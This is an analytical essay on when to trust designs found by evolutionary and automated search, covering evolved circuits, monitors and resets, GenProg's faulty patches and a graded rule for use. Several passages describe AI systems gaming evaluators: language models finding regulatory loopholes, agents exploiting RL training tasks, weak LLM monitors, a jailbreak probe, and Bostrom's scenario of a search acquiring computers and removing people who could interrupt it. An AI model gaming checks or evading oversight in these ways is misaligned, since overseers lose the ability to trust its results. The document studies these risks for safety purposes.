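Many problems that suit evolution have no reference circuit. *Functional Equivalence Checking for Evolution of Complex Digital Circuits* counts incompletely specified problems among the main reasons for evolving circuits. For example, an image filter should remove noise and keep detail, but nobody can list the correct output for every image, so engineers can only test the filter on a sample of images.

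The tone detector has a clear purpose, but no Boolean specification captures how it works. The correct output depends on the length of the last pulse, and a description in logic gates leaves out the physical effect that carries this information. The first ancestor that responded to frequency has the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which did not, so an equivalence checker would find no difference between them.

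### Methods for analysing an unconventional circuit

An evolved circuit may have no parts with separate jobs, so engineers may be unable to explain it part by part. Thompson and Layzell instead asked narrower questions that matter for using the circuit, such as whether its behaviour could change after a long time. They used or proposed several methods:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main difficulty |
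|---|---|---|
| Clamping: hold one part at a constant value and see whether the behaviour changes | Which parts the circuit needs | Some effects are too small or too rare to notice |
| Changing the conditions: vary the input, temperature or supply voltage, or inject a signal inside the circuit | Abilities and weaknesses that normal use does not show | The number of possible conditions is unlimited |
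| Probing: measure a voltage inside the circuit | Whether a part is active and when | The connection itself can alter or stop the circuit |
| Indirect measurement: record power consumption or radio emissions | Activity inside a chip that a probe cannot reach | It may not show where the activity is |
| Rebuilding: simulate the circuit or build it from separate components | Whether the known properties are enough to explain the behaviour | A failed copy does not identify the missing property |
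| Tracing ancestors: find the first one that could do the task and compare it with its parent | Which mutations introduced the ability | The search must have kept its earlier candidates |

Comparing related circuits in the final population can also help, because a mechanism they all share is probably essential. Mathematical analysis gives firmer results than any of these experiments, but it often covers only part of the circuit.

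The methods are most useful together. If a simulation fails to reproduce the behaviour, the engineer may have overlooked some ordinary activity, or the model may lack an effect present in the real circuit. Probing the real circuit and measuring its power consumption can help show which explanation is right. Clamping is best done early because it reduces the number of parts that need closer study.

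Even an incomplete analysis can help rule out a sudden change of behaviour in a circuit with feedback. If such a change happens about once a month, a five-second fitness test has roughly one chance in 500,000 of catching it, and longer tests would make the search far too slow. An analyst can sometimes rule out such a change by showing that the circuit regularly returns to a known state, as the tone detector's logic does during every cycle of its input.

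### Monitors and resets

If engineers still have doubts about a circuit after analyzing it, they can add a second, much simpler circuit to monitor it. When the monitor detects a failure, it resets the main circuit to a safe starting state. The monitor can follow the normal rules of digital design, so engineers can prove its logic correct even if they cannot do the same for the main circuit.

The tone detector's output should change only when the tone does, so a monitor could check for extra changes. If each tone lasts at least half a second, a small counter with a clock could trigger a reset after more than three output changes in half a second. This would catch an output that flickers, but not one that is steady but wrong. To catch that, the monitor would have to recognise the tones itself, which would make the evolved circuit unnecessary.

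A reset helps only if the fault lies in the circuit's internal state. For example, some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron, and started again when he reloaded them. A monitor that detected the missing signal could have reloaded them automatically. But a reset would not restore a circuit that had become too hot, or one that depended on radio signals from a computer that someone had switched off. The rest of the system must also cope without the circuit while it restarts. Understanding how a circuit can fail therefore makes it easier to design both the monitor and the response.

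Another safeguard is to limit what the evolved part can do. AlphaEvolve produced a rule that helps distribute jobs among the computers in Google's data centres. The existing scheduler first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks them, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. Google DeepMind tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

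## What unpredictability means for trust

Monitors and limits make up for what a design's user cannot predict. The user may not know which design the search will return, how it works, or how it will behave in use. Trust depends on the design's behaviour, which the user cannot always predict even from knowing the design or its mechanism.

### The design, the mechanism and the behaviour

When an evolutionary search shrinks a logic circuit and a solver checks each candidate, nobody can predict which gates the search will remove, and the resulting circuit may be hard to explain. Its logic is still certain, because the solver has proved that the circuit's output matches the original's for every input.

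An evolved learning rate can fail in use, even though it is a single number with a known role and is often close to values that engineers choose by hand. In about one in ten of the hyperparameter searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed, the final settings did worse on test data than the first ones tried.

A design that anyone can read can still be wrong. GenProg, the program-repair system that emptied a list instead of sorting it, had been credited in earlier publications with fixing 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two bugs. Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality, which a programmer can see at a glance. Another team had asked developers to work with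 some of GenProg's patches and concluded that the patches were at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues found no sign in that study that any of the developers had noticed the errors.

Users seldom need to predict which design the search will produce, since they can examine the design once it exists. Knowing how a design works helps mainly because it lets them draw conclusions about untested conditions. Engineers disagree about how much of that knowledge they need.

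### Whether someone has to understand the design

One view is that a design nobody understands should not be used for critical work. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), a column in an electronics magazine, says that a circuit people cannot fully understand or re-create is hard, perhaps impossible, to verify fully. The best argument for this view is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought to list, while an explanation can reveal a condition they missed. Anyone who had traced the current through Layzell's NOT gate would have seen that it could reach ground only through the oscilloscope, even if they had not thought to test the gate with the oscilloscope unplugged. With an explanation, engineers also know what to repair after a failure. In critical work even the first failure may be unacceptable, so experience in use comes too late to substitute for an explanation.

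This is too strict as a general rule. A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those nobody thought of, and doesn't require anyone to explain why the circuit has its shape. The rule would also exclude some conventional engineering. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's evolvable-systems group, told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that antenna designers never use Maxwell's equations in practice and learn by trial and error. A defender of the rule could fairly answer that conventional antennas have a long record showing how they fail, which a newly evolved one lacks, but would then be accepting that a good record can substitute for an explanation.

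Thompson and Layzell sought only enough understanding of a circuit to answer the questions that decide whether it is fit for use. These include whether it tolerates outside changes such as drift, noise and ageing, and whether it could suddenly change its behaviour after working normally for a long time. They could largely rule out such a sudden change in the tone detector, even though they had not identified the physical effect behind its timing.

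Their approach works only if the analyst asks the right questions. One oscillator depended on the order in which the board set its switches, which nobody would have thought to ask about. Layzell learned of it only because a soldering iron happened to lose power. The analysis also has to start again for each new circuit. The tone detector has only 32 working cells, but a search that produces thousands of lines of code or many interconnected gates may leave more to analyse than anyone has time for.

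Lohn held a third view, that good measured performance is enough. If evolution produces a black box that does what the customer asked, he told Salon, "I don't care what's in it as long as it works." This view is most convincing where failures do little harm and are easy to see. Google's evolved scheduling rule is an example, since the company can measure whether it saves capacity. Explaining why the rule works would take time and might not change how Google uses it.

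Good measurements can still mislead if they leave out something that matters. Some of GenProg's patches passed the tests by deleting checks but opened new security holes that the tests did not cover. Lohn also described experiments in which a faulty wire had powered the circuits. Repairing the wire ruined many of the most promising circuits, so their scores had depended partly on the fault.

For physical circuits without a digital specification, Thompson and Layzell's position is the most useful, since full understanding may be out of reach and tests alone miss too much. It gives the engineer a definite task, which is to answer the questions that determine whether a failure would be dangerous. If those questions stay unanswered, the demand for understanding is justified, and the circuit should not do critical work.

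### Bostrom's argument from the evolved circuits

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, uses the Sussex circuits to support a much larger claim. They appear in chapter 10, in a box on strange solutions from blind search. The chapter discusses a proposal to make powerful AI safe by building it as a tool rather than an agent that pursues goals. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, notes and comments from an online reading group, quotes the best-known version of the proposal, by Holden Karnofsky. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the user would serve, and the user can ignore its advice.

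Bostrom's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers who do not know how to do a task can state a criterion of success and leave a search to find something that meets it.
2. A solution can meet the criterion by means that the programmers did not intend and would reject.
3. The evolved circuits are examples, and the searches that produced them were weak.
4. Searches of that strength are not hazardous, because a plan to take over the world would include extremely difficult steps. To find one, a machine would probably need a model of the world at least as rich as a normal adult's.
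5. A search powerful enough to find such plans might return one if it scored well. This could happen even if the machine only gives advice, since a user may carry out a plan without seeing all its consequences.

Bostrom adds a second danger, which arises during the search itself. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, and the plan might begin with obtaining more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. He concludes that the safety of a tool may be an illusion. It could be better to build an agent on purpose, so that its makers at least know where to look for its goals.

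The box makes the circuits sound more capable than they were. It describes some as having "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring the board or a soldering iron was plugged in. Bird and Layzell report only that the circuits depended on this equipment. Current flowed through the oscilloscope, and the oscillators that stopped when someone disconnected the iron ran without it after reloading. The experiments don't support the idea that the circuits could tell when someone was watching them. Bostrom also calls the radio a successful solution, though its signal was too weak to meet the researchers' own standard. His third step still holds, because it requires only that some high-scoring designs used unintended means.

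### How far the evidence carries

The step from a criterion to unintended solutions is well supported, and it does not depend on evolution. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations in simulation, leaving out amendments that had later closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies for scoring well under each set of rules, and nobody told it to look for loopholes. The table shows what share of the known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts, and what share of its strategies matched a known loophole:

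| Method | Known loopholes found | Strategies matching a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |
| Plain sampling | 54% | 84% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting with loopholes closed as it found them | 43% | 79% |

Plain sampling did about as well as evolution, so mutation and crossover have no special tendency to find loopholes. Any method that tries many options and looks for high scores can find them. The percentages are weak evidence about other problems, because every regulation in the set had a known loophole and the model may have read about some of them during training.

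Bostrom also describes researchers who bred flour beetles for small populations. The beetles had fewer offspring, as one might expect, but they also ate one another more.

Research on program repair helps explain why unintended solutions are so common. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), the patches a repair system can reach typically include at most one correct patch for a bug and many wrong ones that pass the tests. If there are 20 such wrong patches for each correct one, a search that stops at a random passing patch will find the correct one about once in 21 runs, even though it isn't biased toward wrong patches.

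The circuit experiments are much weaker evidence for the last step, from unintended designs to dangerous ones. They involved ten transistors or a hundred logic cells, and the strange designs did no damage. Bird and Layzell concede that their circuits did not always generalise well, and compare them with organisms that specialise in an unchanging habitat. A radio that needs the laboratory's computers is no use in another room. A plan that caused harm on a large scale would have to keep working in many settings, and a search that tests in only one setting does not select for that. A search that varies its tests, as engineers do to make designs robust, would select for it more strongly, in exploits as well as in sound designs.

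Bostrom's fourth step is more dated than the others. The Sussex searches had no model of the world, but the language models that now write mutations contain a great deal of information about computers and the people who use them. They can write exploits that need several matching parts, and in the Vesper experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, the reviewer found exploits only from the stronger model. These cases support the claim that more capable searches find more elaborate exploits. But the exploits are far from a plan to overpower people, and we cannot judge how likely such a plan is from evidence about packing circles.

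Members of the reading group raised a different objection in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, that how dangerous a search is depends on what it selects for. A machine that searches for the words most likely to make someone build a factory can favor descriptions that hide the plan's drawbacks. If it searches instead for the plan that would work best, a persuasive description gives a plan no advantage. A machine that only predicts the consequences of a plan selects for accuracy. These distinctions narrow Bostrom's conclusion, but his second step still holds, because the plan that scores best may still do harm in a way its user overlooks.

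A further reply is that people noticed most of the exploits and fixed them. Poudel and colleagues noticed a suspicious score, found the missing step and corrected the evaluator. Repairs can also keep up with a large project. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training teams of language-model agents by reinforcement learning. It reports that the developers made 305 fixes in 114 collections of training tasks during the run, although they had audited the tasks beforehand. Some tasks had included their answers, for example in a file history that contained the official solution.

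Descriptions of exploits cover only those that someone noticed, so they cannot show what share went unnoticed. Faults in GenProg's patches went unnoticed for some time. Qi and colleagues cite eight earlier publications about the patches or the methods behind them, but could find no systematic check of whether the patches were correct. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches even gave the right output on the original test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program ended without reporting an error.

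Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a high score means a sound design, but it does not show that powerful searches will usually return dangerous designs. Showing that would require evidence about how often exploits occur, how much harm they do and how many of them people miss.

### The missing denominator

The best-known evidence doesn't show how often evolutionary search surprises researchers. Lehman and colleagues received 90 anecdotes of surprising results, but nobody counted the experiments that produced no surprise. Ninety surprises would be 9% of the total if the contributors had run 1,000 searches between them, but only 0.009% if they had run a million.

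A few studies do report how many cases they checked, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. Oved and colleagues directly checked the winning programs from their evolutionary runs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In that audit, one agent tried to cheat, another repaired the task, and a third tried to solve it honestly.

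| What the researchers counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed but had not | 53 of 55 | 96% |
| PRISM searches whose winner failed the task | 22 of 120 | 18% |
| Command-line tasks that an agent could exploit | 323 of 1,968 | 16% |
| Cloudcast searches whose winner sent no data or misstated its price | 4 of 113 | 4% |
| Transaction-scheduling searches whose winner skipped transactions | 3 of 120 | 2.5% |
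| Circle-packing and Heilbronn searches whose winner failed the task | 0 of 240 | 0% |

These figures measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. The audit measures how many tasks an agent can exploit when it tries to, while the searches ran without instructions to cheat. Much of the variation comes from the evaluator. On circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, the evaluator checks that each program's output is valid. The PRISM scorer accepted programs that answered as few as 2% of requests, so the researchers had to exclude them with a separate rule.

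Even a low rate of exploits can matter to someone who keeps only the best result. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that outscores every sound program, the chance that the best of 40 runs is an exploit is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. In transaction scheduling, skipping transactions inflated the best result for two of the three methods.

Better checks let fewer wrong patches through, but the search may not find correct ones to replace them. When Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those bugs, it produced no patches.

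To estimate a rate across a whole field, researchers would have to list every run before seeing its result, including runs they later abandoned. They would then test each winner with a check that the search had not used, and report the kind of evaluator, the number of candidates and any language model involved. Oved and colleagues point out that they would not have had to rerun their programs if they had recorded one number per candidate during the run, the share of the task it completed.

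The check will miss some exploits, and comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 exploits, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's exploits. If the second reviewer also found half of all the exploits, there are 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different exploits, so about five remain unseen. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of exploit. Reports of failures after deployment, together with the number of designs in use, would show how many exploits had passed every check.

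### A graded rule for use

Without a general rate, the decision has to rest on the particular case. Three questions matter most: how much a failure would cost, whether the specification is complete enough for a program to check, and whether someone would notice a failure in time to act. The table combines them:

| Cost of failure | Complete specification | Incomplete, but failures show in time | Incomplete, and failures can stay hidden |
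|---|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Use the design once it passes the check | Rely on measured performance | Retest on fresh data and inspect samples of the output |
| Moderate | Prove it correct or test every input | Introduce it in stages and keep the old design ready | Have a person review it, and limit what it can affect |
| High or irreversible | Prove it correct, then test the physical product across its operating conditions | Analyse how it can fail, add an independent monitor and test the safe state | Do not use it |

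A change to a chip's arithmetic belongs at the bottom left of the table. A mistake is very expensive once the chip is in production, but the old circuit defines the right answer for every input. Google's scheduling rule belongs in the middle, because poor rankings waste capacity and show up in measurements.

Which column a design belongs in depends on its job. If the tone detector decoded data on a telephone line, the receiver could detect garbled messages and request them again. If it triggered a fire alarm, a steady but wrong output would look the same as the correct output when there is no fire, so nobody should use it for that. The evolved probe for Gemini also belongs in the right-hand column, because an attack it misses may leave no sign. Kramár and colleagues found that it missed more known jailbreaks than the program it evolved from, so it should work alongside other safeguards.

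Engineers can sometimes make a design easier to trust by completing the specification. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that was supposed to spread work evenly among the experts of a language model. It scored well by giving 97% of them a weight of zero. A rule that every expert must take part would have excluded that answer. Limiting what the search can change also helps. In the same experiments, a language model that could rewrite whole files produced more exploits, and subtler ones, than one limited to small edits, because the evaluator had more to check.

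A monitor moves a design out of the right-hand column only if it catches the failures that matter, so the monitor itself has to be tested. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an experiment in which a language model judged whether software patches were malicious and was right 55.4% of the time. A monitor with that accuracy would not justify trusting a design that nobody would otherwise trust.
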